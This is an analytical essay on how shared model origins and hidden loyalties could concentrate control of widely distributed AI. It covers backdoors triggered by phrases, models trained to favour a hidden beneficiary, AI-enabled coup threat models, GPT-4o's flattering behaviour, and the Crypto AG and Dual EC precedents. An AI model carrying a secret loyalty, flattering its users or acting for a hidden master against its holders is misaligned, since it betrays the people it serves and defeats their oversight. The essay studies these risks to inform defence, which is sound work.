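# Shared model origins and hidden loyalties as limits on widely distributed control of AI

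## Why might wide access to AI leave control in few hands?

Diffused control of artificial intelligence means that many separate holders each direct their own capable AI systems. A holder is any person, firm or state that uses an AI system and expects it to follow instructions. Many technologists see diffused control as a safeguard against tyranny, since nobody can easily dominate rivals who have equally capable help. But most holders do not build their own systems. They download, rent or adapt systems that originate with a small number of developers. Systems with a common origin may share a flaw or an undisclosed master, in which case far fewer people may control the systems than give them instructions.

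### The case for many holders

The argument that many independent AI systems would be safer than a few is at least as old as OpenAI. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes a published account of a dinner at which the founders discussed whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or with many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer, because competing systems would check one another much as people band together to stop a wrongdoer. In an interview he and Sam Altman gave at the time, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, Elon Musk said he hoped to tie AI to "an extension of individual human will".

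The fullest recent statement of the case for wide access is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed on 10 August 2026. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong on the merits, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he argues that a single owner of a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to harden every system. He envisions as many people and businesses as possible having agents that serve their users' goals and "check and compete with each other".

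This depends on agents obeying their users. An agent that served its maker would not check its maker, so Zuckerberg defines alignment as an agent sharing the goals of the person who uses it, not the company's. He also expects the market to enforce this. He argues that people will not trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against them, so developers will have solved the problem once billions of people use and scrutinise such agents. That argument covers disloyalty that users can notice, but it is much weaker for disloyalty designed to be hidden.

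Whether wide access spreads control also depends on rough parity between those who hold AI. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024, in a passage that TIME quotes, that if everyone has similar generations of models, institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute replied in the same article that large actors are not all benevolent. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interview podcast, that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between holders stay the same. He said that if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens, and a sudden leap could let whoever makes it take over before anyone else catches up. Buterin (2025) nevertheless argues in *d/acc* for decentralised and defensive technologies that would distribute AI's power across society.

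Meta has a commercial interest in this argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in its report on the essay that the company has long favoured releasing its models openly and has struggled to keep up with rivals that do not. But people with no stake in Meta hold the same view, and the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

One objection to wide access concerns misuse. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror* (2026), David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts that 8.3 billion holders of very powerful tools would settle into a stable balance, given how much work it took to keep two nuclear powers in one. Wroe's worry applies even if every system does exactly what its holder asks. The objection from shared origins is that the systems might not do what their holders ask.

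### Counting holders and counting systems

Suppose, to adapt Zuckerberg's example, that everyone has a superintelligent lawyer and that all the lawyers are copies of one model. Someone at the developer has trained the model to argue slightly worse against a particular company. In every other case, the lawyer follows instructions perfectly. Everyone's lawyer is equally skilled, but the company still wins its lawsuits. Giving the lawyer to another million people wouldn't change this, because their copies would also argue worse against the company.

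Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a more sober version of the point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought study of how a small group could use AI to seize a state. They accept the main argument for diffusion, that different actors could keep each other in check if everyone had the relevant capabilities. In military procurement, a government might buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers so that no single supplier could subvert enough of them to carry out a coup. They consider this insufficient because, if the suppliers all rely on AI from one project, that project might subvert everything they deliver. They therefore want the suppliers to rely on several independent AI projects.

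Zuckerberg partly concedes this objection. He writes that the balance would be even stronger if several leading labs had models with different values that could check each other. He treats this as an improvement on an arrangement that already works. If the objection is right, it is closer to a precondition, and a plan in which one company supplies agents to billions of people does not meet it. He also promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information. That would limit what Meta can learn, but not what Meta, or an intruder at Meta, might have trained the agent to do.

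These risks are not a reason to give fewer people access to AI. Forethought recommends sharing most capabilities widely and warns against merging AI development into one national project. Such a project would leave the government and the armed forces dependent on a single provider and exposed to any flaws in its systems.

### What a holder actually has

How much one holder shares with the next depends on where the system came from and how it reached them.

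A *base model* is one that a developer trains from the start on large amounts of data and that people then use to make other models. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 is an example. A *derivative* is a model that someone makes by further training, compressing or merging the weights of existing models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. One way to make a derivative is *fine-tuning*, which means continuing a model's training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which two researchers, Lamerton and Roger, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models to give them hidden loyalties for study. A hospital might fine-tune a downloaded model on its own discharge letters. The resulting model would write in the hospital's style but keep most of its other abilities and habits from the original developer's training.

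An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download. One example is Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in the same week as Zuckerberg's essay. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on private machines, alter it, and keep it whatever the developer later decides. Meta calls such models open source. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, prefers "open-access". The distinction is useful here because the download may not include the training data or any other evidence of how the weights were produced.

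The alternative is *access through a provider's service*. A ministry that uses ChatGPT sends its questions to computers that OpenAI controls and receives answers. It has no copy of the model to inspect or keep, and when OpenAI changes the model, the change reaches every customer who uses it.

*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another. A start-up could collect a large model's answers to many thousands of mathematics problems and train a small model to reproduce them. Zuckerberg defends the practice on the principle that people should be allowed to learn from anything they can observe. Distillation helps more developers deploy capable models, but it also means that models with different names and separately trained weights may have been trained on the same model's outputs.

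A *backdoor* is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that stays dormant until a particular input or condition appears. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give the example of a model that writes insecure code when its input contains a trigger phrase, and otherwise writes code that looks ordinary.

### Three ways for independence to fail

Many AI systems may carry the same hidden loyalty, an undisclosed and deliberately caused disposition to advance one actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) includes a hostile state and an executive at an AI company among the possible beneficiaries. Control would then only appear to be widely distributed, because thousands of people would give the systems orders but someone else would decide which orders count. An attacker gains more by planting such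 a loyalty in a more widely used model. Banerjee and Aarne point out that if a handful of coding systems write most of a country's software, subverting one of them could compromise software across the economy.

The main reassurance is that someone has to install each loyalty. Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), argues that one actor is unlikely to penetrate every leading developer, so a loyalty in one company's model is probably absent from another's, and models from different companies can check each other's work. He allows two exceptions. A single actor might compromise every leading company, or one company might get so far ahead that no comparable company is left to check it. He thinks the second is more likely than not. Even his hopeful case assumes that holders use models from different developers, so it doesn't apply if they all run derivatives of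 the same model.

**Weaknesses that outsiders can use.** A backdoor triggered by a phrase works for anyone who knows the phrase, not only the person who planted it. A criminal gang or a rival intelligence service might find it by testing and take control, possibly at the planter's expense. Accidental weaknesses can have the same effect. Forethought describes autonomous weapons that one project's AI has designed in a hurry, reusing the same software throughout, so that a few vulnerabilities are enough to compromise most of them. Such weaknesses are easier to defend against than a hidden controller in one respect, because an outsider who discovers one can publish it, and holders who hear of it can stop using the model.

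**A shared failure that nobody controls.** When several systems fail together because of something they share, engineers call it a common-cause failure. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), a blogger's essay on official dependence on a few developers, cites an episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable. OpenAI attributed this to changes in its training rewards, including a new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and admitted that it had no specific test for the problem before release. Nobody wanted the result or gained power from it, but anyone who relied on that version for candid advice was liable to get flattery, whichever side of a dispute they were on.

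The same essay describes a hypothetical crisis in which several governments consult models with similar designs and overlapping training texts. All the models misclassify some minor military drills as preparations for war. Each government receives the same urgent advice, and their countermeasures cause the conflict. prue calls the scenario somewhat absurd, but the mechanism is believable. Officials take the models' agreement as independent confirmation, when the models agree because they were built and trained in similar ways.

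A shared failure of this kind removes the checks that the argument for diffusion relies on, but it does not give anyone control. This is a different problem from control in few hands and calls for different remedies.

### Eleven holders

To calculate the effect of shared model origins, suppose that each of eleven holders has a 5% chance of having a compromised model. The 5% is assumed for easy arithmetic and isn't based on any measurement.

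If the eleven chances are independent, the expected number of compromised models is 11 × 0.05, or 0.55. The chance that all eleven are sound is 0.95 to the eleventh power, about 57%. A compromised majority needs at least six, and its probability is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{11-k}\approx 0.000006,$$

or about 6 in a million.

If all eleven holders use one base model and inherit whatever is wrong with it, there is a 5% chance that all eleven have a compromised model and a 95% chance that none does. The expected number of holders with a compromised model is still 0.55. If three base models instead serve four, four and three holders, the expected number is again the same, and any two compromised base models are enough to affect a majority of holders.

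| Arrangement | Expected number compromised | Chance of none | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven independent models | 0.55 | 57% | about 6 in a million |
| Three base models | 0.55 | 86% | about 7 in 1,000 |
| One base model | 0.55 | 95% | 5 in 100 |

Sharing a base model concentrates the risk without raising the average number of holders affected. Most of the time it looks like the better choice, since the holders are far more likely to have no problem at all. The harm comes in the 5% of cases where every holder has the problem and no sound system remains to detect it. A second supplier may not help. If one base model serves six holders and another serves five, the chance of a compromised majority is still 5%, because the group of six is a majority by itself.

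A coup may need less than a majority of systems. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk (2025), Davidson argues that 10% could be enough if the other 90% respond to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing. One holder in eleven is roughly that share. The chance of at least one compromised model is 43% with independent models and 5% with a shared one, which reverses the comparison for a majority. For at least two, the chances are 10% and 5%. Sharing is worse only from three upwards, where the chances of at least three are 1.5% and 5%. But these figures understate the relative risk of sharing, because they treat all compromises as serving the same person. Two models compromised independently will often serve different people, who may be enemies, while eleven copies of one compromised model all serve the same person.

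Real systems fall somewhere between full independence and full sharing. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard statistical formula to express this as an effective number of independent systems:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\rho}},$$

where $k$ is the number of systems and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between pairs of them. For eleven holders, a correlation of zero gives eleven effective systems and a correlation of one gives a single system. The three-base arrangement in the table gives 2.95, close to the three one would expect. Kohli measured the errors of nine models from seven model families on language-understanding questions and found an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, eleven would be worth hardly more. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated product labelling,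 reports a higher correlation between judges from the same family (0.53) than between judges from different ones (0.34). Both results concern shared mistakes. They bear on failures that nobody controls, and they are no evidence that any two models have the same hidden master.

The calculation also assumes that a shared model has the same 5% chance of compromise as an independent one. The chance could be higher, because a shared model is a more valuable target and attackers should spend more on it. It could also be lower, because a shared model gets more scrutiny, which Zuckerberg argues has made widely used open-source software more secure. But scrutiny would have to cut the shared model's chance of compromise from 5% to about 6 in a million to match the risk that a majority of eleven independent models are compromised.

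Holders might also remove an inherited fault by fine-tuning their models. If each holder's fine-tuning had an independent 50% chance of removing the fault, the risk of a compromised majority would fall from 5% to 2.5%, still thousands of times the risk with independent models.

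## Has a widely sold technology secretly served its maker before?

No record exists from which to calculate how likely an AI model is to be compromised, but cryptography offers two well-documented cases. In one, two intelligence services secretly owned a company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred states. In the other, an intruder ended up using a suspicious weakness in a published standard.

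### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, made machines that governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. Miller (2020) revealed in the Washington Post article *The intelligence coup of the century* that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. He worked from two leaked internal histories, one that CIA historians finished in 2004 and one that German officials compiled in 2008.

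American influence over the company began before the purchase. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his most sophisticated models only to countries that the United States approved. In 1967 the company released an all-electronic machine whose inner workings the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, had designed. In 1970 the CIA and the BND bought the whole company in equal shares for about $5.75 million, and a Liechtenstein law firm hid their names. Only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved.

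The machines produced streams of characters that looked random but repeated often enough for the NSA's experts to find the pattern. The machines did not send anything to their secret owners, so the agencies still had to intercept each message, but they could sometimes read in seconds what might otherwise have taken months. Crypto made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a weakened one for everyone else.

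More than 120 countries used Crypto's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s, and the leaked files identify at least 62 customers. India and Pakistan both bought it, as did Iran and Iraq, which fought each other for most of the 1980s. The same people could read these governments' messages, even though the governments were independent of one another in most respects and anyone counting holders would have counted them separately.

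At times, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines. In 1978 the agency monitored President Sadat's communications with Cairo while he negotiated at Camp David. During the hostage crisis in Tehran, President Carter regularly asked the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, how Iran's leaders were reacting to the latest messages. Inman told Miller that the agency could answer about 85% of the time, because Iran and the Algerian intermediaries both used Crypto devices. The United States also passed intelligence about Argentina to Britain during the Falklands War.

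Crypto AG's owners could learn what Iran's leaders intended, but they could not give orders in the leaders' name. The company is therefore a precedent for one hidden actor gaining an advantage over many holders of a technology at once, but not for that actor directing them.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto. According to The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals About the Nature of US* (2020), the whole Soviet bloc stayed away and relied on its own cryptography. That may be oversimplified, since Miller's list of customers includes Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Romania, though some of those sales could date from after 1989. Building their own machines only partly protected the Soviet Union and China, because a state with a trustworthy system is still exposed through partners who lack one. American spies learned much about both countries by reading what other governments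 wrote about their dealings with them.

### Who noticed, and what they did

Crypto's engineers kept finding the flaws. Peter Frutiger, who suspected that the company was working with German intelligence, apparently fixed the flaws in Syria's machines on his trips to Damascus. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages, and in 1977 the chief executive fired him. The following year the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, became convinced that they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA worried it would be unable to read messages encrypted with it. The factory had put the algorithm into 50 machines before executives noticed, and the company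 sold those machines to banks.

The agencies responded by recruiting Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, as Crypto's scientific adviser. His reputation discouraged the engineers from arguing. From then on, any weakness had to be undetectable by the usual statistical tests and look like a programmer's or user's mistake if someone found it.

Very few people at Crypto had to keep the secret, which helped it last. Several employees knew that something was wrong with the algorithms but didn't know who was responsible. When the chief executive told some of them that the company was not entirely free to do what it wanted, they took him to mean the German government.

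Customers grew suspicious too, but most kept buying. After the Falklands War, Argentina concluded that its equipment had exposed its messages. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and the Argentines accepted this. Iran and Libya both used Crypto machines, and Iran became concerned in 1986 when President Reagan described Libyan messages in such detail that he had evidently seen them decoded. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Buehler, who knew nothing about the operation. It held him for nine months, until the company paid $1 million that the BND had secretly supplied. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts in the publicity that followed, though Iran resumed its purchases almost immediately.

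Some of Crypto's customers stayed with the company for decades after they first became suspicious, even though they had armies, intelligence services and strong reasons to care. Their experience casts doubt on Zuckerberg's expectation that people will abandon an AI agent that acts against them.

Changing supplier might not have helped them either. Former intelligence officials told Miller that the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and propped up a third. In 2007 Switzerland's defence ministry gave members of parliament a fact sheet stating that many manufacturers deliberately weakened the devices they sold to certain customers, at the prompting of the United States and some of its allies. If a government bought from two companies to be safe, the same intelligence service could still have read the messages it sent on both companies' devices.

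### What the Swiss investigators could prove

The fact sheet appears in GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services. The delegation obtained the CIA's history and had no doubt that it was authentic, but found errors in its details about Switzerland. The delegation also reconstructed what the Swiss authorities had done with earlier warnings.

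In 1977 a former head of research at Crypto told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had weaknesses built into machines for export. The police asked the army's signals office to investigate. The office needed a machine that Crypto had sold abroad, and it took until 1982 to get one from a neighbouring state. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although it found that the machine's circuit did not match the user documentation. It then concentrated on the security of Switzerland's own machines, which left no staff for the case.

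After Buehler's release, the police tried again, questioning him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe any alleged tampering; the others had heard rumours. The search for the owners ended at a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, and the police gave up in 1995.

By then the Swiss foreign intelligence service already knew who owned Crypto. It had found out in the autumn of 1993 and set out to break the weakened machines itself, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company. Later it continued this work with American consent. According to Swissinfo, the ministers in office in 2020 had heard of the affair only in autumn 2019. So a weakness that two states had planted was also useful to a third, which had a motive to keep quiet about it.

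Technical inspection did work for one customer. GPDel found that Crypto had never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could test the machines and even influence their design. When another Swiss company sold the government insecure devices, the defence ministry had them fixed. But Switzerland had its own cryptologists and a domestic supplier. The delegation concluded that only a domestic industry could guarantee secure encryption for the government, a guarantee that countries without such an industry cannot get.

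The security of Switzerland's machines was also no evidence that other buyers' machines were secure. When the Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde bought Crypto's international business in 2018, he dismissed the old allegations as rumours. He assumed that the company's government customers had tested its products thoroughly and would have left if they had found anything. Miller's article appeared two years later. The governments on the customer list said very little about it, and Swissinfo suggests this was because commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence.

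Engineers found weak algorithms several times, but their tests never settled the matter, because a weak algorithm can result from incompetence and doesn't show who benefits from it. Only the owners' own records identified the beneficiary, fifty years after the purchase.

### A published standard and a missing number

Anyone who could follow the mathematics could see the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC). Dual EC is a pseudorandom number generator, which expands a small secret into a long stream of numbers that should be unpredictable. Other programs use those numbers to make encryption keys. The NSA designed Dual EC, and NIST, the American standards agency, published it as a standard.

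The generator uses two public constants, $P$ and $Q$, which are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points one can add together and multiply by whole numbers. At each step it holds a secret number $s$. It releases most of one coordinate of $sQ$ as output, and it takes its next secret number from $sP$. Now suppose that the person who chose the constants knows a number $d$ for which $P=dQ$. Then

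$$d(sQ)=s(dQ)=sP.$$

Someone who knows $d$ can guess the few digits missing from an output, multiply the result by $d$, and obtain the generator's next secret number, which determines every later output. Anyone else would have to solve the hard problem that elliptic-curve cryptography in general relies on.

*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) credits this discovery to Shumow and Ferguson, who presented it in 2007. They proved that a master key could exist but could not prove that anyone had kept one, because $Q$ looks the same whether someone picked it at random or chose it knowing $d$. NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC only in 2013, after press reports based on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, and it dropped the generator from its recommendations in 2014.

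In 2008, Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, added the Dual EC generator to its NetScreen devices, which protect private connections over the internet. Juniper chose its own $Q$. In 2013 it assured customers that a second generator processed the output, so an attacker would never see the raw numbers. Checkoway and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the software and found that a programming error made the devices skip the second generator in the default configuration. Other changes in the 2008 release gave an eavesdropper longer pieces of raw output, which made the attack practical. Checkoway and colleagues do not know whether anyone held the number $d$ for Juniper's $Q$.

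In December 2015 Juniper announced it had found unauthorised code in its products. Somebody had replaced Juniper's $Q$ and left the rest of the generator unchanged. That change alone let anyone who knew the matching $d$ decrypt customers' traffic just by listening. Researchers confirmed this by putting their own $Q$ into a NetScreen device and decrypting a single connection without observing any other traffic.

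If anyone held the key $d$ to Juniper's original constant, the intruder locked them out by replacing $Q$, since the old $d$ is useless with a new $Q$. Checkoway and colleagues draw a warning from this for governments that want guaranteed access to encrypted data. The intruder didn't need a leaked key, which is the usual worry about such access, because it was possible to replace the constant itself.

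### Where the comparison with AI fails

A cipher machine has a fixed job that its designers can write down exactly. That is why the Swiss signals office could compare a circuit with its documentation, and why Caflisch and Spoerndli could state how many characters they needed to break a code. Nobody writes down what each of a language model's weights is supposed to do. The developer trains the model on examples and then observes how it behaves, so an inspector has no complete specification to check it against. Inspection took decades to settle anything about Crypto's machines, and in this respect those were the easier case. (The comparison fits AI chips better, since engineers do design their circuits.)

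The lack of a specification also makes planting a weakness harder. The NSA's mathematicians could calculate how weak their algorithm was, but a developer who trains a model to favour someone produces only a tendency, and has to test whether it appears when wanted and stays hidden otherwise. The weights probably don't contain a single constant that identifies the beneficiary, so taking over somebody else's hidden loyalty may be harder than replacing $Q$ was.

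A second difference is that a cipher machine only encrypts. Its secret owners had to intercept the messages, decode them and decide what to do. An AI agent with access to a company's accounts or a ministry's software could act for its beneficiary directly, which would be much closer to control than what the CIA got from Crypto. It would also be easier to notice in one way, because a disloyal agent has to do something, such as move money or leave a security hole in a program, and its holder may have a record of it. A weakened cipher machine delivered every message correctly, so its users saw nothing unusual.

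Crypto could also choose which customers received the weakened version. A company that runs its model on its own computers can do the same, and can change its choices from day to day. With an open-weight model, everyone downloads the same file. The developer can still train the model to behave differently for different people, but it cannot give the most careful inspectors a clean copy, as Crypto in effect did for the Swiss. Anything those inspectors find applies to every copy.

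## How few origins do today's AI systems have?

The more people build on an open-weight file, the further a flaw in it could spread. The best evidence of how many do comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish model weights and others publish derivatives of them. Its records do not cover models that companies offer only through their own services, so closed models need a separate count.

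### Who builds on whom

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can tag it with the name of its parent model, and Lambert and Brand counted these tags by month. They left out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies of a model that were only repackaged to run on a personal computer.

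In January 2024, 1% of new derivatives descended from Qwen, the model family that the Chinese company Alibaba publishes. By February 2026, Qwen's share was 69%, while Meta's had fallen to 11% from a peak of 44% in August 2024.

One can turn shares like these into an effective number of origins:

$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the share of family $i$. The sum in the denominator is the chance that two derivatives picked at random come from the same family. If ten families have a tenth of the derivatives each, $N$ is ten, and if one family has nearly everything, $N$ is close to one. For the eleven holders who share three base models, it agrees with Kohli's formula.

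For February 2026, Qwen and Meta add 0.69² + 0.11², or about 0.49, to the sum of squared shares. The remaining 20% adds almost nothing if it is split among many small families, and 0.04 if it belongs to a single family. $N$ is therefore between 1.9 and 2.05, and two randomly chosen new derivatives had about an even chance of sharing an origin.

Qwen alone had more than two thirds of the derivatives, so "about two" might wrongly suggest two equally large families, neither with a majority.

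February may also have been unusual, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand describe a steadier pattern from May 2025 to March 2026, in which Qwen had at least 40% of new derivatives, Meta and Google had about 10% each, and every other developer had less. If Qwen's share is 40%, $N$ is between 4.5 and 5.6. The effective number of origins therefore falls by more than half as the leader's share rises from 40% to 69%, so the estimate of two is not a settled fact about open models.

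Counting all derivatives, instead of one month's new ones, gives a slightly higher effective number of families. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which lists 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. Qwen's total is 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. The effective number for these three families is 2.6, and including smaller families would raise it.

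But the third-largest source on Hugging Face's list is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions of other developers' models, many of them Qwen's. Unsloth is not really an origin, because a model fine-tuned from its copy of a Qwen model is a Qwen derivative, however it is tagged. Counting all models built on Unsloth's copies as Qwen's would lower the figure for the three families to about 2.2.

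Alibaba says Qwen has over 300,000 derivatives, twice Hugging Face's count (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Part of the gap may come from how derivatives are defined. According to Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, Hugging Face counted over 113,000 models built on Qwen in March 2026, but over 200,000 that merely carried its name in a tag.

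### American models with Chinese parents

According to The AI Wire's summary of the same August report, *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), developers built most American open releases above 100 billion parameters (weights) on top of Chinese models. A Chinese financial news site, 华尔街见闻, reports the same finding for the first seven months of 2026 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. It explains that these releases include fine-tuned models as well as Chinese models that an American company has compressed, converted to another file format or adapted to its own chips.

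Many of the conversions come from AMD, the American chip maker, which uploaded a large number of converted giant models but no original base model of that size. A chip maker may just want to show that popular models run well on its hardware, so the finding is weaker evidence than it seems that American companies build their products on Chinese models. It is better evidence of common origin, because a converted Qwen model is still a Qwen model, and choosing it because an American company published it doesn't make anyone less dependent on the original.

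The United States does produce some large open models. 华尔街见闻 lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, Arcee AI's Trinity-Large and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, which has 952 billion parameters.

### What the counts can and cannot show

All these figures count uploads, regardless of how much each model is used. A model that a hospital network fine-tunes and runs for thousands of doctors counts as one derivative, and so does a model that a student fine-tunes over a weekend and then abandons. Most uploads are probably closer to the student's, since 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

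Downloads aren't much better as a measure of use. Hugging Face counts requests for files, so an automated test that fetches a model every hour adds many downloads, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people adds only one. Rai reports more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, but Lambert and Brand, who include only selected models and filter out some suspicious spikes in the older data, count 942 million in total up to March 2026.

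Download figures also exaggerate the concentration that matters here, because many downloads are of tiny tools. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of repositories (the pages that each hold one model) receive 99.2% of downloads. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search them, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Nobody gives such a model instructions or lets it act on their behalf, so a hidden loyalty in it would have little effect.

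The choice of which models to count matters too. *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*, in The Decoder, reports a Stanford analysis in which Chinese developers had 17.1% of all downloads and American developers 15.8% in the year to August 2025. About two thirds of downloads therefore went to models from neither group. In Lambert and Brand's selected list, American and Chinese developers account for nearly all downloads. The two analyses agree much better on derivatives. The Stanford analysis found that 63% of new fine-tuned models in September 2025 were based on Chinese models, and Lambert and Brand found 70% for February 2026. Lambert and Brand say their conclusions overlap with those of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study by Longpre and colleagues (2025) of 851,000 models and their weekly downloads.

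*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) has the most detailed map of which models descend from which. The researchers collected the descriptions of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and drew family trees from the tags that name a model's parent. One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It has 18 direct descendants, five fine-tuned models and 13 compressed copies. Only two of the 18 have descendants of their own, but through those two the family grew to 147 models over five generations, and someone who downloads a fifth-generation model may never have heard of IBM's original.

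Laufer and colleagues also measured how similar related models are by comparing the text that publishers wrote about each one, such as its licence, languages and tasks. They found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to be more alike than a parent and its child. They did not compare weights or answers, so the finding does not show whether models inherit behaviour.

Their work does give a reason to distrust the tags. With each generation of models, descriptions get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences drift from restrictive to permissive, sometimes in breach of the parent model's terms. A publisher who is careless about the parent's licence may well forget to name the parent too. Missing tags don't necessarily bias the shares, though, because the proportions stay the same if publishers forget to credit Qwen and Llama at the same rate.

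Counting origins is also difficult because "Qwen" is a brand that covers many models. Alibaba told Bloomberg that it had published more than 460 Qwen models, and Lambert and Brand count 66 in the Qwen3 series alone. An intruder who planted a backdoor in one of those models would reach only its descendants, so for that threat there are many more than two origins. But if Alibaba itself were disloyal, or someone had lasting access to its training process, the whole family would be at risk, and the shares above measure this kind of exposure to a developer.

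### Use instead of uploads

OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, has data on which ones people actually run. It gave Lambert and Brand monthly totals for its ten most-used open models, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. By this measure, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, led with up to 75.6% of tokens in June 2025. By January 2026 its share had fallen to 31.1%, while Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, had 27.2% with a model released only the month before.

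| Measure | Leader's share | Effective number of origins |
|---|---|---|
| New derivatives, December 2023 | Mistral, 57% | 2.0 to 3.1 |
| New derivatives, when Qwen is near its 2025–26 floor | Qwen, 40% | 4.5 to 5.6 |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | Qwen, 69% | about 2 |
| OpenRouter tokens, June 2025 | DeepSeek, 75.6% | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| OpenRouter tokens, January 2026 | DeepSeek, 31.1% | 3.8 to 5.9 |

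The ranges allow for developers whose exact shares are unknown. The last row assumes that no third developer had more than Xiaomi.

Use of open models on OpenRouter became less concentrated over the same period that new derivatives became more concentrated. The two measures probably reflect different groups of users. People who fine-tune a model themselves tend to want a small one that is cheap to train, and Qwen has 44% of downloads among models below 10 billion parameters. People who send requests to a service can use a giant model without owning the computers to run it, and DeepSeek has 47% of downloads among models above 250 billion. A state worried about its most capable systems should focus more on the group using giant models through a service. However, OpenRouter is only one service, and its customers may not be typical.

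### Closed models

Companies that keep their weights private have no downloads or derivatives to count on Hugging Face. Coding agents, which use a language model to write and run software, now fetch files from Hugging Face by themselves, and these requests give a narrow view of how much these companies' products are used. The AI Wire reports that Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, made 67.8% of such requests in April 2026, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. Market shares rarely move that fast, so a few heavy users or a change in how Hugging Face identifies agents may explain part of the swing. Hugging Face hadn't yet identified the programs behind nearly a quarter of July's requests.

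$N$ can never be higher than the number of separate origins, so the number of developers limits it even if we don't know their market shares. In a hypothetical case where four developers supply all closed models and have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of users, $N$ is 3.3.

Closed models do add to the variety available to holders as a whole. If half of all holders used those four developers and the other half used open models with an effective number of two, the combined figure would be

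$$N=\frac{1}{\frac{0.5^2}{3.3}+\frac{0.5^2}{2}}\approx 5.$$

If 90% of holders used closed models, the combined figure would be about four. It cannot exceed the sum of the two separate figures, which is 5.3 here. This is moderately good for diffused control, because a world with both kinds of model has more origins than a world with either kind alone. The calculation assumes that no closed model shares an ancestor with an open one.

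### Relations that the counts miss

That assumption is hard to check. A company can download an open model once, train it further on its own computers and sell access to the result under its own brand. Hugging Face then records one download but no derivative model. Customers see a new name and may count it as a new supplier when they try to spread their risk.

According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's Llama model and its architecture. A buyer who compared a Chinese model with an American one in that period might have been comparing two models that shared an origin.

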